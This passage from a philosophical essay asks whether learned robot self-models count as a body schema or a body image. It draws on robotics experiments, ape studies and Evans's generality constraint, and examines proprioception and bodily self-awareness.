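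Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on nine simulated tasks in which a Unitree G1 humanoid had to, for example, pick up an object, carry it and put it down. The policy succeeded in 221 of 270 attempts. Ψ₀, a general-purpose model for humanoids with 75 times as many parameters, succeeded in 220, and Diffusion Policy, a widely used method with no built-in body structure, in 111. The new policy computed each batch in 13.9 milliseconds, compared with 148 for Ψ₀ and 394 for Diffusion Policy. On a physical G1 that had to push a trolley and throw rubbish into a pedal bin, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, Ψ₀ in 13 and Diffusion Policy in 3. It succeeded less often on a wheeled robot called Fetch, opening a fridge in 34 percent of attempts, about the same as a much larger model.

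To test how much the latent schema contributed, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Diffusion Policy's network and kept the same image encoder. For a fair comparison, they gave both versions a single summary of the image, without separate queries from each joint. On two tasks that combined walking with handling objects, successes fell from 42 to 5 out of 60. On a task that only involved passing an object from one hand to the other, they hardly changed, at 18 and 19 out of 30. Each version was trained only once, but the large contrast suggests that the body structure matters most when many parts have to move together.

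Letting each joint query the image separately raised the total on the three tasks from 60 to 75 of 90. In one task, the robot had to carry a box, and the commands to its arms, hands and waist came to depend heavily on the box, although nobody had specified where the policy should look. The box covered only 10 to 15 percent of the image but accounted for 31 to 46 percent of these commands' sensitivity to the image. The walking commands depended on the whole scene.

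The policy's schema still differs from a human one. The policy rebuilds it while computing a movement, not while the robot carries it out. Every round of computation uses the same image and joint readings, and the robot performs the whole batch of actions before the policy takes in a new observation, whereas a person peeling a fig gets feedback throughout.

It is also unclear how much the latent schema describes. Training rewards the policy for reproducing the demonstrated commands but doesn't test the schema against physical measurements, such as the length of a forearm. Zhang and colleagues separately trained their screw-motion method to predict the positions of robots' links, and it remained accurate well outside the range of its training data, where standard networks failed. This shows that the method can represent a body's geometry, but not that the schema inside the trained policy does.

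Zhang and colleagues trained the policy separately for each simulated task, so a robot trained this way on a hundred tasks would have a hundred latent schemas. People appear to share more of the schema between tasks, since practice at grasping with a grabber also changed how they pointed.

| | Kinematic model | Camera-trained occupancy model | Body Schema Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Predicts positions, which a controller uses to reach | Predicts shape, which other programs use to reach, avoid obstacles or diagnose damage | Generates commands |
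| Format | Joint angles and distances | Mainly visuo-spatial | Close to sensorimotor |
| Direction of fit | Descriptive; the controller supplies the goal | Descriptive; the planner supplies the goal | Combines current posture with a proposed movement; unclear how much it describes |
| Updating | Posture continuously, geometry by refitting | Posture continuously, shape by retraining | Rebuilt in each round of computing a movement; connections between parts fixed |
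| Closest human counterpart | Body schema, in part | Body structural description, used for action | Body schema |

### The argument from learning

A simpler argument for calling all these models schemas is that most of them are learned through movement, they improve by reducing prediction error, and robots use them to choose what to do. Their use in choosing actions is a good reason, because it concerns function. Prediction error is a poor reason, since a robot could learn a model of a table in the same way, by pushing it and comparing the result with its prediction.

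Learning through movement would be stronger evidence that a robot's self-model is a body schema if human schemas also developed that way and if things with the same origin had to be of the same kind. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how human schemas develop. Wadle, in *The Contributions of the Bodily Senses to Body Representations in the Brain*, describes three views. The traditional view is that infants acquire the schema after birth by moving more or less at random and noticing how touch, vision and proprioception go together. Andrew Meltzoff and others think the same process begins in the womb, where a fetus touches its own body and the uterine wall. Gallagher and colleagues think the schema is innate and movement only reinforces it.

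If newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, that would be evidence that some kind of schema exists at birth, because an infant would need to represent the position of its own tongue to do this. But several attempts to replicate the imitation studies have failed. Recordings of brain activity in newborns show maps of the body, though these may be only the sensory maps that relay signals from the skin and muscles. Such maps exaggerate some body parts and arrange them differently from the body itself, so they would be a poor guide to where the limbs are.

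Wadle asks what a fetus could learn from its senses. Feelix, an imaginary creature with only a sense of touch, could learn that its skin forms a continuous surface, because neighbouring receptors respond to overlapping areas, but it could not learn its own size or shape. Signals from receptors in the muscles and tendons aren't enough by themselves to determine a joint's angle. Wadle nonetheless concludes that motor babbling in the womb could produce something recognisable as a body schema, though not quite a mature one, but doesn't claim that this actually happens in fetuses.

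The robot arm on the table isn't given its link lengths, but its sensors measure every joint angle in degrees. A fetus would have to work out the angles as well, so even if infants learn by babbling, they solve a harder problem than the robot does.

Phantom limbs in people born without those limbs complicate the dispute further. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, discusses AZ, a woman born without forearms or legs who had felt phantom ones for as long as she could remember. An innate model of the body could explain this, but so could a lifetime of watching other people move, and Metzinger does not choose between them. Gallagher and colleagues accept that nobody has found such phantoms in the body schema, since people born without an arm do not plan movements as though they had one. They suggest that the innate representation deteriorates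 without use. The schema and the image may also have partly different origins.

Learning through babbling would not make a robot's model a schema, even if every human schema came from babbling. Robots also acquire occupancy models by babbling in front of a camera, and the format of those models is closer to the image. Body Schema Policy is the closest fit to a schema, but requiring babbling would exclude it. It learned from about a hundred demonstrations per simulated task, and its designers specified how the joints connect.

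### Hoffmann's comparison with people and octopuses

The roboticist Matej Hoffmann places robot models closer to the body image than to the body schema. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) compares body representations on several scales, including how explicit and how centralized they are. On many of these scales, conventional robot models are at one end, followed by the human body image, the human body schema and, at the other end, the octopus.

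The child-sized humanoid iCub illustrates the robot end. It has a single model of its body, which every program that needs the robot's geometry uses. The model describes the step from each joint to the next with two lengths and two angles, all copied from the design drawings. An octopus may have nothing comparable, as researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system. It may reach without needing to know how long its arm is, by making a bend in the arm, aiming the base of the arm at the target, sending the bend outwards and stopping when the suckers touch something.

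Many areas of the primate brain represent the body. These areas overlap and specialise, and information about where the hand is may be spread over large groups of neurons. Hoffmann argues that this arrangement makes animals robust, because they can often find another way of doing something after an injury. When a robot has only one body model, a mistake in it affects everything that relies on it.

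Hoffmann compares robots with Ian Waterman, the deafferented patient IW. On this comparison, a robot has an extreme form of body image and no body schema. Hoffmann acknowledges that robots, unlike Waterman, have proprioception, which is an important difference. An industrial arm measures its joint angles far more precisely than a person can feel them, so it has the information that Waterman lost. The comparison also assumes that deafferented patients lack a schema, which de Vignemont doubts.

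The self-models of newer robots can be near the animal end of one scale but not the other. An occupancy network is implicit, because no single weight stores the length of the forearm, but it is also central, because one network serves many tasks. Hoffmann (2022), in *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, observes that networks trained to grasp from camera images are specialised for that one task. Body Schema Policy is both implicit and specialised, which moves it towards the animal end of both scales. The argument that robots have only an explicit, central model therefore applies well to iCub's standard model and the simulator-based models that Bongard and colleagues used, but much less well to recent learned models.

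Hoffmann also contrasts the standards by which body models are judged. Engineers usually judge a robot's model by its accuracy, as Chen and Tan did when they measured errors in millimetres, while an animal's model is good if the animal's actions succeed. Zhang and colleagues judged their policy mainly by its success at tasks, so in this respect too it resembles an animal's schema.

Accuracy is harder to interpret. Hoffmann cites work by psychologist Matthew Longo suggesting that the body representations people use for action are less accurate than those they use for conscious perception. This is compatible with de Vignemont and colleagues' suggestion that the schema is more precise, since a precise estimate can still be inaccurate. It fits less well with the illusion experiments in which people's movements were more accurate than their reports. A robot model's accuracy to within a few millimetres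 is therefore not evidence that the model is a schema or an image.

Robot self-models are at best counterparts of the working schema, not of the protective schema, which keeps the body from harm. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, point out that few robots have artificial skin over their whole body, and that existing skins register contact but almost never anything like pain. Robots also have little sense of their internal condition. An occupancy model can help an arm avoid a board, but only because a programmer set the planner to reject collisions. The planner would also reject a collision with a soft cushion.

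### Widening the term

Some roboticists avoid choosing between schema and image by using "body schema" more broadly. In the survey *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, Phuong Nguyen and colleagues use it to cover the body structural description as well, for several reasons. If people come to perceive their bodies by moving them, there may be no sharp line between representations for action and for perception. The way a limb looks also affects where people feel it to be. Most robot models called "body schemas" already include a description of the body's structure, and the rest of the body image is so poorly defined that engineers would struggle to build it.

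On this usage, an occupancy model is a body schema by definition. That may be convenient in a laboratory, where the same network often serves both purposes. But the wider term can no longer be used to express the difference between JO and KE, two patients with contrasting pointing errors. Calling an occupancy model a body schema also doesn't give it a sensorimotor format or a goal of its own. Two roboticists could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is a body schema, if one used the term as Nguyen and colleagues do and the other as de Vignemont does.

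### Metzinger's three orders of embodiment

The philosopher Metzinger classifies embodied systems by whether they model their bodies and whether they experience them. *1-3E*, a commentary on this theory, illustrates it with a worm, a robot and a person. The worm has *first-order embodiment* because it moves by exploiting its body's physical properties and probably has no model of its body. A system with *second-order embodiment*, such as the robot, has an unconscious body model, which it can use to control movement and to represent movements it is not making. A system with *third-order embodiment* also experiences the body as its own, as people normally do when awake.

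The robot in this example is the four-legged machine that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built, nicknamed the "starfish". Metzinger concludes from it that a system does not have to be alive to have a self-model, and that the model does not have to be conscious. He also thinks that self-models probably began as a way to organise movement, without language or concepts. The robot supports this idea only by showing that such a model is possible, since engineers designed it and it has no evolutionary history.

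Second-order embodiment resembles Gallagher's body schema in that both guide movement without awareness. But Metzinger's category does not depend on a model's format. A kinematic model, an occupancy model and an unconscious visual map would all be second-order if a robot used them for control. The theory therefore distinguishes the starfish robot from a worm and a waking person, but it leaves open whether the robot has a schema or an image.

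Critics have questioned the boundaries between the orders. Quadt (2018), in *First-Order Embodiment, Second-Order Embodiment, Third-Order Embodiment*, objects that Metzinger says too little about how a purely physical body gives rise to a body model. Quadt suggests that the body's structure limits what the model can represent. The arm on the table is a simple example, because every pair of readings it collects already reflects the lengths of its links.

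A separate dispute concerns the boundary between second- and third-order embodiment. According to *1-3E*, Metzinger holds that conscious experience of the body is what makes it possible to tell one's own body from other people's. The commentary argues that an unconscious body model could be enough. The humanoid system that learned to pick out its own body supports the commentary. Unless that system is conscious, telling bodies apart doesn't require third-order embodiment.

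### What behaviour can reveal

Researchers who study animals face the same classification problem but cannot inspect the model. Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, gave two tests to 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a Dutch zoo. In one, the researchers provided small hand mirrors and counted how often the apes used them to examine or touch themselves. Two chimpanzees accounted for 26 of the 27 recorded instances, and one of them, Erika, inspected an abscess on her nose. The remaining instance, by a gorilla, was too brief to count as recognition.

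The other test used a box of food with a lid on top. In its hardest version, the box stood on a pole, so an ape had to climb onto the lid and then move its own body out of the way to open it. Chimpanzees opened the box in about 98 percent of attempts and gorillas in about 97 percent.

Young children begin to pass similar tests at about the same age, which had suggested a shared ability. In apes, performance on the mirror test did not predict performance on the box test. But almost all the apes failed the mirror test and almost all passed the box test, so there was little variation to reveal a correlation.

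The box results are also compatible with different body representations. An ape might think of its body as an object holding down the lid, which would involve the body image. Or it might feel the lid push against its feet and shift its weight, which would require only a body schema. The apes had practised on easier versions and could watch each other, so some may simply have learned what worked. Vanhooland and colleagues leave all these possibilities open.

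Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, argues that better evidence would come from varying the relation between the animal's body and the obstacle, for example by offering openings of different sizes to animals of different widths. Researchers should also use new shapes, to rule out learned habits, and watch what the animal does before it commits itself. It would be informative if an animal approached several openings but tried to enter only the one it could fit through. Such tests could show that an animal takes its own size into account, but not whether it does so with a schema or an image, since either could represent size.

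A robot that passed Khvatov's tests would be just as hard to classify from the outside. The humanoid that reached through a hole in a board had to take the size of its arm into account, but a film of the reach would not show the format of its model. Engineers can also change the model without changing the body. If they set the length of a 0.25 m forearm to 0.20 m in the robot's software, the hand will overshoot the block by 5 cm. If a picture of the arm drawn from the same model also shows a short forearm, then one representation is both guiding movement and depicting the body. De Vignemont and colleagues could not rule out a single representation of this kind in people, and engineers would expect to find one in a robot with only one central self-model.

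## The generality constraint and awareness of one's own body

Even if a single representation both guides a person's reach and lets them picture their arm, they may not be able to use it to think about the arm. Function, format and direction of fit describe what a representation is for and how it works. Evans's generality constraint concerns whether a thinker can reuse the ideas in one thought to think others, and philosophers disagree about how far awareness of one's own body meets this constraint.

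### Thoughts as combinations of abilities

Evans wrote that anyone who can think that a is F must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought" that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau point out that this sentence gives only half of Evans's view. Evans adds in a footnote that each thought lies at the intersection of two series, one that varies the predicate (a is F, a is G, a is H) and one that varies the subject (a is F, b is F, c is F).

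The constraint follows from Evans's view that having a thought exercises separable abilities. A tourist who has memorised "the soup is cold" and "the train is late" in a foreign language, each as one block of sound, lacks the equivalent abilities with words. The tourist may use both sentences on the right occasions but can't form "the train is cold" because they never learned which sounds mean "train" or "cold".

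The generality constraint is compatible with both Evans's view that concepts are abilities and the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that they are symbols in a mental language. But it has to apply to ideas and not to the things they are ideas of, a distinction that Clapp and Duhau find blurred in Evans's wording. The distinction matters because a person can have two ideas of one thing. Someone who sees their own arm on a security monitor may not realise that it is theirs. "That arm is bent" and "my arm is bent" are then different thoughts about the same arm.

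### A grid of nine thoughts

Suppose a warehouse worker, Mina, is standing near a robot and a long metal crate. A gap between two sets of shelves is 60 cm across, and anything that won't fit across it counts as too long for the gap. With three ideas of things and three of properties, Mina can form nine thoughts. The table shows how she might check each one.

| | is bent | is too long for the gap | was damaged yesterday |
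|---|---|---|---|
| My arm | Feel the elbow | Try to stretch the arm out in the gap | Remember a fall |
| That robot's arm | Look at it | Measure it | Read the maintenance log |
| The crate | Look along its edge | Measure it | Ask whoever moved it |

Mina only has to understand what it would be for each of the nine thoughts to be true. She does not have to believe any of them, and she may be unable to check some. For example, yesterday's damage may have left no trace, and the log may be missing.

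She needs six ideas for the nine thoughts. With ten subjects and ten predicates, she would need 20 ideas for 100 thoughts. If she learns what it is for something to be insured, she can immediately think three new thoughts, whereas a creature that had learned nine separate responses would have to learn three more. This explains why thoughts with reusable parts are useful. Evans makes the stronger claim that a creature whose state has no reusable parts is not thinking that a is F at all.

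The "is bent" column is hard to fill because Mina feels the bend in her own elbow but sees the bend in the robot's. To apply one idea to both, she has to take the bend she feels and the bend she sees to be the same condition. A creature could respond well to each without connecting them. It might straighten its arm when it felt cramped and back away from a robot that was about to unfold. The crate adds a second difficulty, because an arm is bent when it flexes at a joint, while a crate is bent when its metal has warped. If Mina means "flexed" in one case and "warped" in the other, she is using one word for two ideas. To fill the column, she needs a more general idea, such as not being straight.

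To fill the "my arm" row, Mina has to think about her arm in ways that do not depend on what she currently feels in it. Proprioception gives her the arm's present posture but no information about yesterday, so to think that her arm hit a door then, she has to understand that it is the same arm she now feels bending. The idea "my arm" also combines "my" and "arm", which she can use separately to think about her keys or Tom's arm. Because "my" refers to Mina, the whole row depends on her having an idea of herself.

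### Thinking of oneself as one person among others

Evans held that people cannot think about an object unless they know which object it is. As Sainsbury (2025) explains in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, Evans thought the most basic way to think of an object is by what distinguishes it from everything else. The number 3 is distinguished by being third in the series of numbers, and a statue by being a statue and occupying a particular place at a particular time. People usually think of a statue in a less basic way, for example as "this". Evans allowed such ideas as long as the thinker knows what it would be for "this is the statue at place p at time t" to be true, even without knowing which place and time would make it true.

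For thoughts about oneself, the corresponding sentence is "I am the person at place p at time t". Suppose Mina gets lost in the warehouse and finds a screen that shows each worker as an unlabelled dot on a floor plan. She does not know which dot is hers, but she understands what it would mean for one of them to be hers. The worker it represents would be standing where she is, and the dot would move when she walked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought*, Evans thought that having an idea of oneself requires understanding that one is an object among many in an objective world.

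The generality constraint helps explain why Evans required so much. Mina can think that Tom was born in a hospital, so the constraint requires that she be able to think the same of herself. She has no memory of her birth, and no feeling in her body could give her the thought. She can understand it because she knows what it is for a person to be born in a hospital, and what it would be for that person to be her.

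Evans also thought that ideas of oneself have special links with action, as the story of Oedipus illustrates, and with certain sources of information. When Mina has a headache, for example, she is disposed to think "I have a headache" without first working out whose headache it is. Evans compared "I" with "here", since someone who sees a weasel can think "there's a weasel here" without first identifying the place. *Self-Identification and Self-Reference* notes that Evans extended this treatment to judgments about one's body, whereas the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had confined it to judgments about one's mind.

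These links are dispositions, so they can exist even when no information is coming in. Anscombe imagined a person in a sensory deprivation tank, anaesthetised and without memories, who wonders "How did I get into this mess?" On Evans's account, this person can still think about themselves because their idea of themselves would respond to bodily sensations if there were any. A body schema may have similar links with proprioception and action. It is much harder to see how it could supply the understanding that one is a person among others, which Evans also required.

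Sainsbury thinks that Evans set the standard for thinking about objects too high. Students who hear a lecturer say "David Hume was an eighteenth century empiricist philosopher" seem able to think about Hume straight away, even if they do not meet Evans's standard. Sainsbury also objects that a person must already understand "this" to know what it would be for "this is the statue at place p at time t" to be true, so that knowledge can't be what first enables them to think of the statue as "this". Evans admitted he was "quite unable to give a general account" of what such knowledge consists in.

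In *Understanding Evans*, Grush defends Evans against other critics who take the standard to be stricter than it is. Someone who sees a tomato in slightly the wrong place can still think about it, provided they can discover where it really is. Mina, lost in the warehouse, can think about herself for much the same reason. This does not answer Sainsbury's objection about explanation, which seems to apply to "I" as well as to "this". But a philosopher who accepts the objection can keep the generality constraint, because it requires an idea of oneself to recombine with other ideas and does not by itself determine how that idea picks out the right person.

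### How much recombining is enough

Evans meant the constraint to apply to theories of human thought. The philosophers Elisabeth Camp and Peter Carruthers have since used it as a test of whether a creature has conceptual thought. Clapp and Duhau argue that anyone who uses the constraint must settle three matters that Evans left open.

One question is what counts as an ability. Under anaesthetic, Mina cannot think any of the nine thoughts, but she has not lost the ability to think them. A newborn could think all nine after some years of learning, but that does not mean the newborn has the ability now. A usable version of the constraint has to specify which conditions can be unmet while the thinker still has the ability.

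Another question is what it takes to entertain a thought. The thinker might only need to recognise that the thought is the kind of thing that could be true, or might have to grasp what would make it true, or even be able to check whether it is true. Clapp and Duhau find that Fodor's best-known argument depends on leaving this vague. Fodor observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and inferred that the content of a thought is built from the contents of its parts. The inference works only if grasping a thought involves representing what would make it true, and Fodor did not say whether it does.

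Evans excluded from the generality constraint combinations in which the predicate does not suit the subject's category. For example, someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime, even though that sentence is grammatical. With this exclusion, Mina would not fail the test if she could not understand "the crate is double-jointed". Camp has argued against such limits, partly because people can draw inferences from odd sentences of this kind.

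Even with the odd cases removed, ordinary people probably cannot entertain every remaining combination. Evans suggested that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". Carruthers proposed a weaker version, which requires a creature that can think "a is F" to be able to combine each of the two ideas with some others, but not necessarily all. He argued that honeybees and some other invertebrates could meet this standard.

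The choice of version can change the result. Suppose a creature can think only three of the nine thoughts in the grid: that its arm is bent, that its arm is too long for the gap, and that the crate is too long for the gap. Its thought that its arm is too long for the gap passes Carruthers's version, because the creature can combine "my arm" with another predicate and "is too long for the gap" with another subject. The creature fails Evans's version because it cannot think that the crate is bent, although it has an idea of the crate and an idea of being bent.

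Camp also thinks conceptual thought requires stimulus independence. A creature would fail this requirement if it could represent the crate as too long for the gap only while pushing it against the shelves, no matter how many cells of the grid it could fill in that situation.

Susan Hurley argued in 2003 that an animal can act for reasons without being able to generalise in this way. She described such animals as occupying "islands of practical rationality". A monkey might work out which of two rivals ranks higher from how each treats a third, but be unable to reason in the same way about which of two trees has more fruit. In terms of the grid, it could fill one block of cells but make no use of those ideas anywhere else. Hurley can therefore credit animals with real reasons in some contexts without crediting them with fully conceptual thought.

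According to Clapp and Duhau, the more plausible a version of the constraint is, the less it tends to prove. Even people fail the strictest version, while almost anything passes the most lenient one, so passing it means very little. A verdict on whether a creature's awareness of its body is conceptual is therefore incomplete without the version used.

### Representations tied to one's own action

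Some representations of the body seem to fit the grid only under the laxest version of the constraint. In *Past, Space and Self* (1994), John Campbell called a representation *causally indexical* if its significance lies in its consequences for the subject's own action. "Within reach" and "too hot to handle" are examples. An ape can show a practical grasp of "within reach" by stretching towards near fruit and climbing towards fruit that is further away, without thinking about itself or the length of its arm. If the ape's grasp consists only of this ability, the representation's significance lies entirely in what the ape does.

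Such a representation is not a general idea of being within reach. The ape stretches out its arm for fruit within its own reach, but it needs to do something else, such as hurry, when fruit is within a rival's reach. It could learn to hurry then without representing anything that the two situations have in common. Similarly, if Mina's body schema represents her arm as too long for the gap only by making her keep her elbow bent, that representation does not help her think that the crate is too long for the gap.

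The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) describes a related view of vision, which it associates with Campbell and John Perry, on which a person sees a wall simply as ahead, and the experience does not specify whom it is ahead of. Perry illustrates this with an isolated people who have never left their home, Z-land. When they say "it's raining", they mean that it is raining in Z-land, but they don't need to mention the place because they never discuss the weather anywhere else. In the version in *Self-concernment without self-reference*, anthropologists give them mobile phones, and once the Z-landers start to describe their weather to people elsewhere, they need an idea of Z-land.

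Proprioception never concerns anyone else's body, so it might not need to represent whose body it concerns. Roberto Horácio de Sá Pereira's *Self-concernment without self-reference* quotes the philosopher Meeks, who wrote in 2006 that proprioceptive states concern oneself only in that they "regulate and mediate one's own behavior".

Meeks denies that proprioceptive states represent the person who has them. Meeks's wording comes close to confining bodily awareness to control, but Meeks does not deny that the person can later use the information in a judgment. Musholt thinks that bodily experience supports such judgments. None of these philosophers holds that proprioceptive information can be used only to control movement, though their views could be extended that way.

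Sá Pereira agrees with Meeks that proprioception need not represent the self, and uses the generality constraint to oppose philosophers who think it represents the self nonconceptually. One of them is Peacocke, whose example is an animal that sees a predator coming towards it. Peacocke thinks the animal represents itself, since whether its experience is accurate depends on where the predator is relative to the animal. In Peacocke's account, the animal can also combine different things it represents about itself, without inference or concepts, by keeping something like a file on itself.

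Sá Pereira replies that anyone who credits the animal with "that predator is coming towards me" should also credit it with "I am in danger" and "I must escape". The animal then seems to combine one idea of itself with several predicates, as the generality constraint requires of a concept. Similarly, when a thirsty animal sees a pond to its left and runs to drink, it is natural to regard its behaviour as the result of an inference, which needs the same "I" in both premises. So if there is good evidence that the animal refers to itself, that evidence also supports a primitive concept of self that does not depend on language.

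If there is no such evidence, Sá Pereira recommends leaving the self out. The animal then represents something like "the pond is to the left of x", which is true or false only relative to a particular animal. Similarly, whether "it is noon" is true depends on the time zone, even though the sentence doesn't mention one.

This argument is more persuasive on a weak version of the constraint than on a strong one. Being in danger and needing to escape belong to a single kind of episode, so an animal that could think only those things about itself would be more like Hurley's monkey than like Mina. The pond example is also weak because thirst could strengthen an animal's tendency to approach water, so that thirst and the sight of the pond together make it run without the animal representing itself.

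### Whether feeling one's body is already self-consciousness

Bermúdez thinks there must be a simpler form of self-consciousness that exists before the concept of self, because the obvious explanation of that concept, as mastery of the word "I", is circular. "I" refers to whoever produces it, but to apply this rule, a speaker has to know "I am the one producing this word", which is already a thought about oneself. Bermúdez calls this the paradox of self-consciousness.

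Bermúdez finds it partly in proprioception. As Musholt summarises the argument in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, self-conscious thought has three main features. It refers to the thinker, and not by accident, it bears immediately on action, and it has a certain protection against mistakes about who it concerns. Bermúdez argues that proprioception has all three. The information it supplies is always about the perceiver, people act on it at once, and someone who feels their leg bend through proprioception does not have to work out whose leg it is.

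Musholt thinks the third feature counts against Bermúdez. If proprioception represented the self, it could presumably misrepresent it, and someone would have to explain why it never does. No such explanation is needed if proprioception doesn't represent the self at all. A person then adds the idea of themselves when they judge "my leg is bent", without having identified anybody. In reply to a commenter, Musholt said she was not certain she had a convincing argument that rival views could not explain the same protection from error.

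Musholt's idea that nonconceptual content is know-how also affects how the generality constraint applies to it. She adopts the philosopher Adrian Cussins's suggestion that such content has different standards from thought. A belief about the position of a cup is true or false, whereas know-how for reaching the cup is better or worse depending on how well it guides the hand. On this view, know-how that does not recombine like a belief is not a defective belief, because its function is to guide action.

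Sá Pereira doubts that Musholt has refuted Bermúdez. Musholt accepts that perception and proprioception contain information about the self implicitly. If implicit information counts as part of what an experience represents, Bermúdez can say that he needs no other nonconceptual self-consciousness. The disagreement is then largely about whether an experience can represent someone when no part of it stands for them.

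Other objections concern what Bermúdez and his allies mean by self-awareness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics reply that even if proprioception is guaranteed to give people information about themselves, being aware of something that is in fact oneself is not the same as being aware of it as oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes M. G. F. Martin's version of this objection. When people think "I", it is obvious to them that they are thinking about themselves. If bodily awareness were the source of such thoughts, it should be just as obvious to them that the body they feel is themselves. But Descartes could coherently wonder whether he was identical to his body.

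De Vignemont also separates awareness of a body from awareness of oneself. In the interview *Body Meets Self* (de Vignemont, Millière and Serrahima, 2020), she contrasts a creature that can represent only "this leg is bent" with one that can represent, even nonconceptually, "my leg is bent". She thinks some animals are probably like the first. To be like the second, a creature has to be able to tell where its body ends, treat what lies inside that boundary as mattering to it, and refer to itself in general. The last ability does not come from bodily awareness, so on this account feeling a leg bend is not enough to represent it as "my leg".

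### Evidence from people without proprioception

Howe (2018), in *Proprioceptive Awareness and Practical Unity*, argues that when Ian Waterman and other deafferented people lost proprioception, they lost something more important than an efficient means of controlling movement.

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy claimed that without awareness of the position of one's limbs "action is impossible". Waterman's recovery shows that this is too strong. At first he was bedridden and could not control his movements, but he learned to walk and dress by watching his limbs. This might suggest that he simply used sight instead to know where his hand was.

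Howe thinks this misdescribes the change. When most people see a glass to their left, they know at once roughly how to move to reach it, because they see it as to the left of a body they feel all the way to the fingertips. Someone deafferented from the neck down also sees the glass to their left, but doesn't feel their body below the neck. To reach the glass, they have to look at their hand as well and work out a path from the hand to the glass. Howe compares this to telling a friend who is feeling for a glass on a high shelf to move "more to the left". The reasoning is much the same whether the hand is the friend's or one's own.

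An experiment with GL, another deafferented patient, supports this account. She can normally point at objects as accurately as other people. But when Cole and Paillard asked her to point at a glowing target in a dark room, where she could not see her hand, she did much worse than other people. Howe concludes that proprioception unites what people perceive with what they can do, and that vision cannot replace it in this role. In her view, proprioception is essential to being a unified, self-conscious agent.

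Waterman's early experience suggests that control also affects whether a body feels like one's own. In the interview, de Vignemont recalls that Waterman did not at first feel that his body was his. She describes him as feeling pain in "some legs" at first, and in "his legs" after he regained control of his movements. She thinks the loss of control explains the change in feeling.

Neither argument shows that thoughts about one's body depend on proprioception. Waterman can look down and judge that his hand is to the right of the glass, and even when his legs did not feel like his own, he could think about them and describe how strange they seemed. But he was already an adult when he fell ill, and he could still feel his head and neck, so his case cannot show whether someone who had never had proprioception could acquire an idea of themselves. Howe's argument is about how perception guides action,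 so it gives proprioception a larger part in agency without making it conceptual.

### From feeling crossed legs to judging that they are crossed

Evans, Musholt and Bermúdez accept that bodily information is nonconceptual, which means that a person can have it without having the concepts needed to describe it. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that bodily information can never enter conceptual thought. The second claim does not follow from the first, and everyday judgments show that it is false.

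An adult sitting at a desk feels, without looking, that their legs are crossed, and judges "my legs are crossed". A small child could have a similar feeling without a concept of crossing or of a leg. The adult has those concepts, and a concept of self, and can apply them to what they feel. The resulting thought meets the generality constraint in the ordinary way, because the same person can also think that Tom's legs are crossed, that their own legs were crossed during yesterday's meeting, or that their fingers are crossed.

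The feeling both prompts the judgment and gives the person an unusually direct reason for it. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone in a tangle of bodies might see a broken arm and wrongly take it for their own. A person who sees crossed legs under a crowded table could make the same mistake, because they have to decide whose legs they are. Someone who judges from proprioception doesn't have to decide this. They can still be wrong about the posture, as people are when vibration makes a still arm seem to straighten, but they are not wrong about whose arm it is.

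This protection depends on how human bodies are connected. De Vignemont contrasts "my legs are crossed" with "I think", where the protection comes from the nature of mental states. If surgeons could connect one person's nerves to another person's legs, the first person might feel crossed legs that were not theirs. Musholt accepts that this may be possible in principle but holds that it makes no difference to people whose proprioception comes only from their own bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Evans considered a more extreme case, in which a person's introspection concerns one individual and their bodily experience concerns another. He thought that such a person's "I" might fail to refer to anyone.

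Bodily information can enter thought, but in some people some of it may only guide movement, even if they have all the necessary concepts. For example, a patient with numbsense can point to a touch that they cannot report, which suggests that information about the touch guides the hand but is not available for judgment.

It could also be true of the body schema. Signals from the joints and muscles contribute to both the body image and the schema, and someone who judges that their legs are crossed may be relying on the image. The judgment therefore shows that proprioception can contribute to conceptual thought, but not that the representation that guides the legs when they uncross can do so.

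## Whether a self-model can recombine what it represents

In a person, it is hard to tell whether the representation that guides the legs also contributes to the thought that they are crossed. A robot with no language system is a simpler case, because anything it represents about its body must come from its self-model and the programs that use it. We can therefore check which of the nine thoughts in Mina's grid the robot has the parts to form. The humanoid that reached through a hole in a board is a good candidate, because its self-model covers its whole body and its planner uses the model to compare postures.

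### Combining any posture with any point

The occupancy model in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* takes a point in space and 36 numbers that describe the robot's joint angles, position and orientation. Any state of the robot can be combined with any point. If each joint had only ten settings, there would be 10²⁹ postures. The researchers recorded the physical robot in fewer than 26,000 images, so almost every posture the planner tries is new to the model.

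The two-link arm shows what this kind of combining amounts to. With the shoulder at 30 degrees and links 4 cm wide, an accurate occupancy model gives these answers:

| | Fills the point (0.30, 0.30) | Fills the point (0.43, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow at 45 degrees | Yes | No, 12 cm clear |
| Elbow straight | No, 9 cm clear | Yes |

Suppose training covered only the two cells that contain "yes". If the model also gets the other two right, it has gone from "a is F" and "b is G" to "a is G" and "b is F", at least in form. But the rows of Mina's grid are different things, while the rows of this table are two postures of one arm, and a posture is a property the arm can have. Every cell therefore has the same subject, this arm, and concerns whether it would fill a certain point with its elbow at a certain angle.

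### Planning as stimulus independence

The planner relies on this combining when the arm has to pass through the hole. It builds a tree of postures, starting with the arm hanging down. At each step it picks a candidate posture, finds the nearest posture already in the tree and moves a little way from that posture towards the candidate to get a new one. It adds the new posture to the tree only if the body predicted by the self-model doesn't overlap the board. It stops when the predicted hand reaches the light. The resulting paths contained 155 postures on average, and the planner checked them before the arm moved.

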